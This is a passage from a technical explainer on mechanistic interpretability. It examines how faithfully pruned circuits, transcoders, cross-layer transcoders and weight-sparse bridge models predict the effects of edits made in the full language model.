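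A network with random weights has no learned mechanism to find, so the mask must have created whatever the subnetwork does. The screw comparison still partly holds, though, because a mask that can create a circuit in a random network didn't necessarily create every circuit it finds in a trained one. The circuit's performance is compatible with either possibility, so determining whether the mask found or created it requires looking inside the full network.

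### The same problem in pretrained language models

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied how altered surroundings affect circuits in pretrained language models. Under this alteration, which they call *context distortion*, the kept components compute as before, but their inputs come partly from replacement values. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether a standard faithfulness score ranks the better one higher. The score was based on KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full network's. The better circuit was the one that gave the full network's answers more often on unseen prompts or, in a task about completing a range of years, gave valid answers more often.

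They compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found for four tasks, including IOI. When discarded signals were replaced with values from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the worse circuit trailed by only about one to two percentage points on average, and some disagreement is expected because one measure compares whole distributions and the other only the chosen answers. Zero ablation made the score far less reliable. Among edited versions of a known circuit for the year task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, where it trailed by an average of 25.5 points.

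To test whether the surroundings were responsible, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the discarded signals to their values in the full network and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, some restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60, restoring about 5% of the places where discarded signals enter, typically 17 connections, was enough. Because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, the experiment shows that surroundings can decide such a comparison but doesn't measure how often they do. The small repairs matter for map-building because a circuit may contain the right components and still malfunction if it lacks a few inputs that keep those components working normally.

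### Matching in training, diverging on new inputs

Proxies can fail in this way even when they keep every component. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified one attention head in a small transformer and left the rest unchanged. The model predicted closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. One simplification projected the head's queries and keys onto the few directions along which they vary most. Another grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.

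With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. Their predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. The simplified head seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed on harder strings.

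A third simplification put all of the head's attention on the best-matching token. It erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original on strings nested deeper than any in training. A proxy can therefore make a network look either less or more capable than it is.

In larger models trained on Java code, Friedman and colleagues again found that simplified heads matched the original less well on other programming languages, though not on Java with deeper nesting. The match was worst for a head that helps copy earlier words. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in unseen languages. These models are tiny by current standards, but the lesson for a map is general, because a simplification fitted to some data keeps what varies most in those data, which may not be what the network depends on elsewhere.

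### Circuits made of the network's own neurons

One way to make the identity map more reliable is to disturb less of the network and test the edits in the full network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Many recent circuits consist of learned features, which only approximate the network's activations. Neurons are already part of the network, so they don't introduce this error.

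Arora and colleagues scored each neuron and kept those with the highest scores, rather than training a mask. A neuron's score is the difference in its activation between two contrasting inputs, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly it affects the output. The estimate needs only one backward pass because they treated the network's nonlinear steps as fixed on the given input. This method doesn't search for a combination of neurons with low loss, so it has fewer chances to build a circuit from accidental effects. Drori expects graphs built from such scores to be more faithful for this reason, but adds that someone should check. The commenter who described cancelling ablations suspected, but had not verified, that recent work on neurons has the same problem.

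The main test was subject–verb agreement, for instance choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". If m is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong verb, the score is

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full network) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that averages replace all the neurons that could belong to the circuit. A second score, completeness, has the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and about 200 neurons came close to both. In this test, only MLP neurons were candidates for ablation, and the attention heads went on running. This leaves the neurons in more normal surroundings, but it also means that the 200 neurons are not a full account of how the model does the task.

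A second experiment tested predictions about edits. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and used automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 that fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant in the full model. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron over 50 such questions, and in most of them this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

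This is better evidence for the identity map than a circuit's score, because the edit and its effect are both in the full model. But the evidence is selective, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and chose each group's multiplier from a range of −4 to 4, most of which lies well outside ordinary activity.

### Fixing the map first and bounding the error

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) takes a more formal approach. It fixes the map as the identity, so the only choices are which units to keep and what to put in place of the others. Sutter and colleagues' objection to very flexible maps therefore doesn't apply. In the simplest version, a constant c replaces a unit. If w is the list of weights leaving the unit and b is the next layer's constant term, changing b to b + cw has exactly the same effect, so the unit can be removed, leaving an ordinary smaller network.

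Under simple assumptions, the best constant is the unit's average activation, and the cost of replacing the unit is

variance of its activation × squared length of w

The second factor keeps the ranking from depending on how a unit is scaled. The common ReLU neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change the network's output, but ranking units by variance alone would then favour this neuron for no good reason. Asiaee rescaled units at random in an image classifier and kept half of them. The sets that the variance rule chose before and after rescaling overlapped no more than expected by chance, while the rule with both factors chose the same set every time.

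The formal part is a bound on IIA. Suppose that the reduction changes each logit by at most ε. The leading answer's margin over the runner-up then shrinks by at most 2ε, so the answer can change only if the margin was 2ε or less. From this it follows that

IIA ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D/ε²

where M(2ε) is the share of interventions that leave the full network with a margin of at most 2ε, and D is the average squared error in the logits. The last term covers the cases in which the error is larger than ε. If the margin is never below γ, the bound becomes 1 − 4D/γ². With a margin of at least 1 and D = 0.01, IIA is at least 96%. With D = 0.25, the bound guarantees nothing.

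The measured results are modest. Asiaee reduced the last layer before the output in two image classifiers and tested them with 2,000 interchange interventions. With half the units kept, IIA was 67.5% in the smaller classifier, compared with 53.8% for a random choice of units, and only 36.9% in the larger one. Replacing the removed units with linear functions of the kept ones gave 28.2% in the smaller classifier, worse than the random choice. These experiments cover one layer of fairly small networks, but they measure how much cutting harms interventions, which task accuracy can hide. In a separate test on an image transformer, ten rounds of retraining after pruning brought every method, including random pruning, to within 0.7 points of the original accuracy.

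### Signs that the map has failed, and what to check first

The easiest check, which needs no interventions, is to run the circuit and the full network on the same inputs and plot each kept component's activation in one against its activation in the other. If the component has kept its role, the points lie close to the diagonal. A line parallel to the diagonal suggests that swaps between inputs may carry over but that setting the component to zero will not. A shapeless cloud means that the component has a different role in the circuit, whatever the circuit's score. The same two runs also give the attention patterns and normalisation factors. It is a bad sign if a head attends selectively in the network but evenly in the circuit, or if the circuit's residual stream is much smaller in magnitude than the network's.

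Running the pruning procedure on a nonsense task with the same inputs shows how small a circuit it can produce when there is no mechanism to find. A real circuit should be clearly smaller. *MechRL* (2026) uses three other checks: whether the circuit contains the components that earlier human analysis found, whether ablating it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of equal size does worse. These are worth running, but the last is a weak test of an optimised mask, because even the 30-node nonsense circuit would almost certainly do better than 30 random nodes.

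If several simple rules fit the prompts used for pruning, the test set needs prompts on which those rules give different answers, like the same-gender names. Repeating the pruning from different starting points can reveal the problem even when nobody has thought of the rival rule, because circuits that give the same answers on the old prompts may give different answers on new ones. An edit meant for general use also needs testing on text unrelated to the task, because one component can have different functions on different parts of the input distribution (*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*).

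Before relying on the circuit, one should make the planned edit in the full network and compare the size and direction of its effect with the circuit's prediction. A faithfulness score cannot replace this test. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared such scores with how much performance a model kept after being pruned using the circuits. The correlation was positive on some tasks and negative on others, and in the clearest case, circuits with higher scores preserved less performance.

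## Replacement models with a built-in translation

A circuit cut out of a network is only as easy to interpret as the network's own parts. A *replacement model* replaces certain layers, usually the MLPs, with more interpretable components. These components send their output to the same place as the layer they replace, so their output weights give a translation, available before any experiment, of what each component would add to the full network's residual stream.

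### The decoder as an intervention map

The usual substitute for an MLP is a *transcoder*, a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations. It takes the MLP's input vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one *feature*, a learned unit meant to stand for one concept. A row of the encoder W_enc determines which inputs activate the feature. The matching column of the decoder W_dec, the feature's *decoder vector*, is what the feature adds to the output per unit of activation. Training minimises

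‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP's output, and the second penalises activity, so the transcoder learns to build each output from few features. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input, so it describes what a layer contains rather than imitating what the MLP does.

The decoder supplies the intervention map. If an edit changes feature i from z to z′, the matching edit in the full network is

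MLP output + (z′ − z) · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector. If z is 3 and dᵢ is (0.5, −1), switching the feature off adds (−1.5, 3) to the MLP's output. Adding only the difference preserves the rest of the real output, including whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

In the square, the encoder serves as τ, and the decoder carries edits from the proxy to the network. The encoder takes the MLP's input, but the decoder changes the MLP's output, so encoding the same input again after the edit gives the feature's old value. The edit transfers only the feature's effects, so the square can commute only for the features of later layers and the network's final output.

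The same vectors give the direct effect of one feature on another in a later layer. When both features are at the same token, this effect is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder row. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders mainly because this dot product doesn't depend on the input.

### Features that write to several layers

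When each MLP has its own transcoder, near-copies of a feature often appear in consecutive layers. One reason is that the residual stream grows with depth in many networks. Normalisation then shrinks the share of older information, so the network has to keep amplifying any information that later layers still use.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), in which a feature takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output is

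ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a(k) holds the activations of the features that take their input at layer k. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the norm of feature i's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

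Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Academic groups can train smaller CLTs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe Circuit Tracer, an open library that builds graphs from either kind of transcoder.

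### Exact agreement on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with a CLT gives a complete replacement model, but its errors compound because each layer gets slightly wrong inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on varied text, only at positions where the full network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest CLT for the research model gave the same top token as the full network in 50% of these cases. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar limit in an image model, where replacing only late layers kept results close to the original but replacing all layers for all tokens did not.

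To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They run the full network on the prompt and, at each layer and token, record the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. They add this difference back as a constant, the *error term*. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier token) and the normalisation scaling factors at their recorded values. Every activation and logit on this prompt then matches the full network's exactly.

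Freezing also makes every step between one feature and the next linear. A feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and an *attribution graph* represents these contributions as edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The graph omits how the network computed where to attend. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

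The exact match is not evidence about mechanism, because the error term is defined as the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give an exact match, since the error term would then equal the whole MLP output.

A transcoder can also have the wrong mechanism when the error term is zero. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, until it made up about 5% of the transcoder's training examples. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole list, which the network does not have, because training penalizes one active feature less than three.

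Suppose this feature writes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three places, and no other feature is active nearby. On the repeated list it gives (1, 1, 1), which is right. If an edit lowers x₁ to 0.5, the network gives (0.5, 1, 1) but the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Anyone using the transcoder to plan this edit would wrongly expect it to lower the second and third values too.

Olah also argues that such divergence is limited because each transcoder has to reproduce the real network's state after a single layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This constraint is weaker for a CLT, whose features can write to the output of a much later layer.

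### Carrying an edit into the full network

*Constrained patching*, as Ameisen and colleagues call it, carries over to the full network an edit that multiplies a feature by M. The researcher first runs the full network on the prompt and records its MLP outputs and attention patterns. The encoder gives the feature's activation a. At each layer in a chosen range, the researcher adds (M − 1) · a times the feature's decoder vector for that layer to the recorded MLP output. In a second run, the MLP outputs stay fixed at these altered values up to the end of the range, and the attention patterns stay at their recorded values. The MLPs after the range compute their outputs normally. The researcher then encodes the later layers and compares the changes in features and logits with what the graph implies.

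Adding the change at each layer while the network runs would be simpler, but it can count the same effect twice. Suppose a "Copenhagen" feature has an activation of 1, and we follow a single direction in the residual stream that favours "Denmark". The first layer writes 4 in this direction. The second layer reads that 4 and writes half of it, 2, for a total of 6. The CLT gives the feature decoder values of 4 and 2, which reproduce both layers' outputs exactly.

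Switching the feature off should remove its whole contribution of 6 and leave 0. Subtracting 4 at the first layer leaves 0 there, so the second layer has nothing to amplify and its output also drops to 0. Subtracting the feature's 2 at the second layer then gives −2. Constrained patching avoids this error by subtracting both amounts from the recorded outputs, which gives 4 − 4 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0.

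But the second layer might instead get its 2 directly from the word "Copenhagen", without using the first layer's output. The CLT would be the same, but the methods would give different results.

| Way of switching the feature off | Total if layer 2 amplifies layer 1 | Total if layer 2 uses the word directly |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract at each layer during the run | −2 | 0 |
| Constrained patching, layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
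| Constrained patching, layer 1 only | 0 | 2 |

The decoder vectors alone therefore don't determine the edit. Whoever builds the mapping also has to choose where the range ends, and the right choice depends on how the full network's layers rely on each other, which the CLT doesn't represent.

A longer range removes more of the feature's own output, but it also overwrites more of the network's response to the edit. Suppose the second layer also responds to the first layer's 4 by writing 3 in a direction for "European capital". This 3 should disappear after the edit. If the range includes the second layer, the 3 stays, because the fixed output changes only by the edited feature's share. If the range ran to the last layer, every MLP output would be fixed in advance, and the experiment would not test how the MLPs respond.

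*Iterative patching* lets features inside the range respond to the edit. After the edit at one layer, it encodes the changed stream at the next layer to get new feature activations, decodes them, and repeats this to the end of the range. It then passes the result to the full network. In the example, a "European capital" feature would fall to zero. But inside the range this response comes from the CLT, so the method assumes part of what a test is meant to establish. Errors also build up with each round of encoding and decoding. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching the better test of a graph, even though it is the less complete edit.

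### Which effects test the map

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", its graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the features for a number ending in 6 by −1, and the model gave 98 instead of 95, with high confidence. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the paths are separate. They caution against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

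The features in such an experiment belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the full network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the check is therefore partly independent of the transcoder, since a replacement model that misrepresented the network would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' edges on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in the graph in turn, patching from the layer where it takes its input to two layers later, and measured the relative change in every downstream feature. Each pair of features in the graph has an unsigned influence score that combines all the paths between them. The Spearman correlation between these scores and the absolute size of the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports using a graph to identify which features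 matter to which others, but it doesn't show that the graph predicts the direction or size of an edit's effect.

Some of this agreement is also nearly automatic. A direct edge is the source feature's activation times the product of its decoder with the target's encoder. In the experiment, patching adds the source's decoder vector to the residual stream, and measuring the target applies the target's encoder. With attention frozen, the two calculations are nearly the same, whatever the network's own MLPs do. If the patching range ends at the layer where the target takes its input, agreement is guaranteed. So if a graph shows feature A raising feature B, B raising C, and C raising a word's score, the change in B is little evidence that the map is right. The changes in C and in the word's score are better tests because they depend on how the full network's MLPs respond.

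*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested such an indirect effect in Qwen-3, a family of open models, using a separate transcoder for each layer. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. The graphs contained features for the planned word, which fed into features for saying "a" or "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by 5 drastically improved results on prompts where the models had wrongly chosen "a", while multiplying random features by 5 didn't help.

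They then repeated both edits with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Ablation now did less harm, and boosting made the answers worse as often as better, so most of the original effect must have passed through intermediate features, as the graphs indicated. This strongly supports one step of one mechanism, although the edits had almost no effect on prompts where the right answer was the more common "a".

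Ameisen and colleagues compared the models more broadly by making the same perturbation in the local replacement model and the full network and measuring how each state changed. They perturbed earlier features, random directions and directions that features are sensitive to, with attention frozen in both models. One layer later, the cosine similarity of the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. When the cosine is 0.8, no rescaling can bring the squared error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so at that depth the changes differed mostly in direction, not size.

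The predicted direction gradually became less accurate over further layers, and the predicted size could be badly wrong, more so with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the full network rescales an enlarged vector and the local model doesn't. The predictions are therefore most reliable a few layers downstream of an edit and much less reliable for the final answer, which is usually what the edit is meant to change.

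### Why edits often need exaggerated strength

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the network's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change it. In one experiment, the network completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the feature for words whose second letter is "A" had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a larger one. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often used values well above its normal range.

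They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism. Several features may contribute to the same mechanism, part of it may be in the error terms, and the edit stops at the end of its range. If a feature carries a third of a signal, setting it to zero removes only that third. Removing the whole signal requires multiplying the feature by −2, since (−2 − 1) × ⅓ = −1. Grouping related features, as they did in most experiments, reduces the need for such factors. But grouping takes judgement, and labels are an imperfect guide. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), CLT features that activate on similar text and promote similar words can still have different causal effects.

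The innocent explanation may well be right, but an edit that works only at −5 shows that the map is wrong about size, and it may push the full network's activations out of range. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Their case studies are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than that the map can predict it.

### Copenhagen, and chains that disappear

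A CLT can remove steps that the full network takes. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the research model should answer "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed this path into features in the first layer. CLTs are designed to do this, and it makes the graph much easier to read.

But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The CLT graph does not show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the full network contains it, the CLT is unfaithful here. If the loop is real, suppressing the Denmark feature halfway through the layers should also weaken the later Copenhagen features, whereas a CLT with a single early Copenhagen feature predicts no such change.

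Lange and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a network whose mechanism they had set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. A pair of per-layer transcoders recovered both steps, but the CLT reconstructed every output perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer.

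On an input where both XORs are true, the full network's second layer computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we set the result of one XOR to 0 between the layers, the second layer computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the answer changes. The CLT gives the right answer on all 16 possible inputs, but it computes that answer directly from the original inputs, so it wrongly predicts that this ordinary edit has no effect.

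Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. Activating another feature in a later layer adds to the penalty, but giving an already active feature more decoder vectors adds little, because the penalty uses their joint length. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, although their lengths sum to 4. In GPT-2 small, they found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. This fits their theory, but the same pattern could appear if the CLT worked as intended and represented each lasting signal once, where it first appears.

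Lange and colleagues give more specific evidence from a real mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The model has memorised a software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders contain features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying these features by −0.7 changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph resembled pure memorisation.

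They concede that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could be right and the extra structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. But the edits changed the full network's output on text it couldn't have memorised, so the verb features are useful for intervention whichever graph describes the mechanism better.

In comments on an earlier version, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for inputs on which the toy CLT fails. The reply was that two different mechanisms can agree even on unfamiliar inputs. For anyone building an intervention map, the altered XOR is already a relevant failure, because the wrong prediction is about the effect of an edit. Another reader had tried the most promising repair, which penalises each decoder vector separately, on CLTs for Qwen 3 and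 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

Lange and colleagues suggest testing this directly by blocking what one layer passes to the next and checking whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the layers were contributing to the same feature in parallel, and a CLT can fairly merge them. Otherwise, the intermediate step is real and the map needs a component for it.

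### How a layer responds to small edits

Even a per-layer transcoder can incorrectly predict how an edit changes its own layer's output. For small edits, that change depends on the layer's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output number changes per unit of change in each input number. The error term corrects the transcoder's output on one prompt but not its Jacobian.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. *Neuron features*, whose encoder and decoder are both close to those of a single MLP neuron, matched the MLP as well on their own as the whole transcoder did, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted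 for a large share of the activity in late layers, often more than half.

The other features also depended heavily on the random starting point of training. Of a million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second training run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. This is a problem for a map, since the effect of editing a feature that disappears on retraining may reflect the transcoder more than the network.

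There are two replies to the low similarity. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features, so a transcoder can't reproduce an MLP in which many more directions matter. Olah adds that a perfect match may not be desirable. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, much of the real Jacobian could be a by-product of this sharing. Ignoring the by-products is reasonable if the aim is a clean explanation, but an edit in the full network goes through the whole Jacobian, so the mismatch still matters for predicting edits. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions, and their measure gives equal weight to directions that no realistic edit would use. Their result is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often edits fail.

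Training can reduce the mismatch. In Olah's toy example, penalising differences between the two Jacobians removed the false feature for the repeated list. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a mixture of small matrices, each of which switches on for certain inputs and transforms the layer's input. In early experiments on the 18-layer model, the mixture's Jacobian was substantially closer to the MLP's than a transcoder's was. The transcoders' match also seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. The mixture is a more faithful substitute, but it lacks the fixed decoder vectors that made the translation simple, because the vector each matrix writes depends on the input.

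Another option is to keep the neurons, as Arora and colleagues did. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained one linear correction to the result. This matched the full network's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders still did better on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron was in almost no cases. A researcher who wants to edit such a specific concept may therefore have no neuron to use. The transcoder feature is then a candidate, but its later effects need testing in the full network.

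## Training a second model to match the first at chosen places

A transcoder imitates one layer, and that layer determines where it fits in the network. A proxy can also be an entire second model. Its builder chooses in advance which of its states should match which states of the full network, then penalises mismatches during training until the correspondence holds. The bridges of Gao and colleagues work this way, and so does interchange intervention training, which trains a model on the outcomes of swaps. Either method can produce a very good match, but because training partly creates that match, it is harder to tell what it reveals about the full network.

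### A model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained *weight-sparse transformers* as readable proxies. These models have the usual layers, but after every training step the researchers set all except the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They start with all the weights and keep fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few *channels* (individual coordinates of the residual stream), which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

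In one such model, a simple circuit closes Python strings. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark, then copies whether it is single or double to the end of the string.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far this readability extends. For each sampled weight, a language model wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. The weight counted as interpretable if, on new text, most of its effect remained when it was kept only where the rule held, and little remained when it was kept only elsewhere. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The sparse models are easier to read, but most of their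 nonzero weights still have no reliable short description.

### How bridges tie the two models together

The dense model is already trained, so only the sparse model and the bridges change. There is a bridge before each attention block and each MLP, which makes eight for a pair of four-layer models. Its encoder f is a linear map that then keeps only the largest values, and its decoder g is linear. If h_d and h_s are the dense and sparse residual streams at the same point, training adds this *reconstruction loss* at every bridge:

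error(f(h_d), h_s) + error(g(h_s), h_d)

The error is the mean squared difference, normalised for scale. A translation can have a small error and still lose a detail that later layers use, so Gao and colleagues also train on hybrid runs. Each run crosses one bridge, in either direction, and its loss is the KL divergence between the hybrid's output probabilities and the dense model's. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary next-token prediction loss.

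With eight blocks, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each block. The training covers only runs that switch models once, eight in each direction, so it never includes a run that leaves the dense model for one block and then returns. Gao and colleagues describe these single-switch runs as a first-order approximation to the full set.

### From one sparse channel to a dense edit

To carry over an edit, Gao and colleagues run the sparse model on two prompts that differ in the feature of interest, such as the type of the opening quote. At each token t, they compute

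change in the dense model = s · r · (a′ₜ − aₜ) · g_k

where aₜ is the value of channel k on the prompt they want to edit, a′ₜ is its value on the other prompt, and g_k is the row of decoder weights for that channel. The strength s runs from 0, for no edit, to 1, for the full difference.

The factor r corrects for scale, because the bridges map between the raw residual streams but the edit applies to the normalised vector that the next block takes as input. If the sparse stream typically has size 10 and the dense stream size 20, a normalised sparse value must be multiplied by 10 before decoding and the result divided by 20, so r = 10/20 = 0.5.

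Suppose the channel has the value 3 at a double quote and −2 at a single quote, and its decoder row is (0.2, −0.4, 0.1). The difference is −5, so at full strength the change to the dense model's activations is

0.5 × (−5) × (0.2, −0.4, 0.1) = (−0.5, 1, −0.25)

At half strength it is (−0.25, 0.5, −0.125). Tokens at which the channel has the same value on both prompts get no change.

The quotation mark and `return True` trials described earlier both used this formula. Each had its own sparse model, bridged to the same dense model. The `return True` edit, which had the weaker effect, changed a channel that feeds the last MLP. This channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon.

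The effect may be weaker because the edit changes the last MLP's input but not the residual stream that bypasses it, so any information about the line already in the stream can still influence the answer. The bridge may also have translated only part of the channel's role. The trial can't distinguish these explanations.

Both results could occur even if the dense model has no circuit like the sparse one. Taking the difference between the dense model's activations on the two prompts also gives an edit that should favour the other answer, without using the sparse model. Comparing the two edits at equal size on new prompts would show whether the sparse model contributed anything beyond a direction that separates the answers.

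### The cost, and what has followed

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, partly because of the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built to multiply solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method can't fully explain a frontier model, and suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals.

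In the version they presented at ICML in 2026, Gao and colleagues still call their work on existing dense models preliminary, and there has been little follow-up work on bridges. The code Drori released with *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* can train bridges, but the post reports no results for them. The public release *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, by asher577, contains a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a small dense one, but no test results. The two hand-picked trials therefore remain the main evidence that edits transfer across a bridge as intended.

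### Training on swaps

Bridge training uses only activations from ordinary runs. *Interchange intervention training* (IIT) trains on the outcomes of edits themselves. Geiger and colleagues start with an algorithm and an alignment, then change the network's weights to minimise

Σ Loss( P(b, V ← s), N(b, Π(V) ← s) )

summed over pairs of a base b and a source s. The notation is the same as for IIA. The algorithm's output after a swap serves as the right answer for the network after the matching swap. Unlike IIA, this loss has a gradient that training can follow.

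The "and" network from earlier, with an IIA of 81.25%, shows how an update works. With the base (false, true) and the source (true, false), swapping h₁ gave a total of only 0.95, so the network wrongly output "false". The gradient flows back through both runs. Through the source run it raises the weight from x₁ to h₁ from 0.45 to 0.5012, and through the base run it raises the weight from x₂ to h₂ from 0.5 to 0.5512. The output weights rise slightly too, and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.9488. The same swap now gives

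1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 ≈ 1.08

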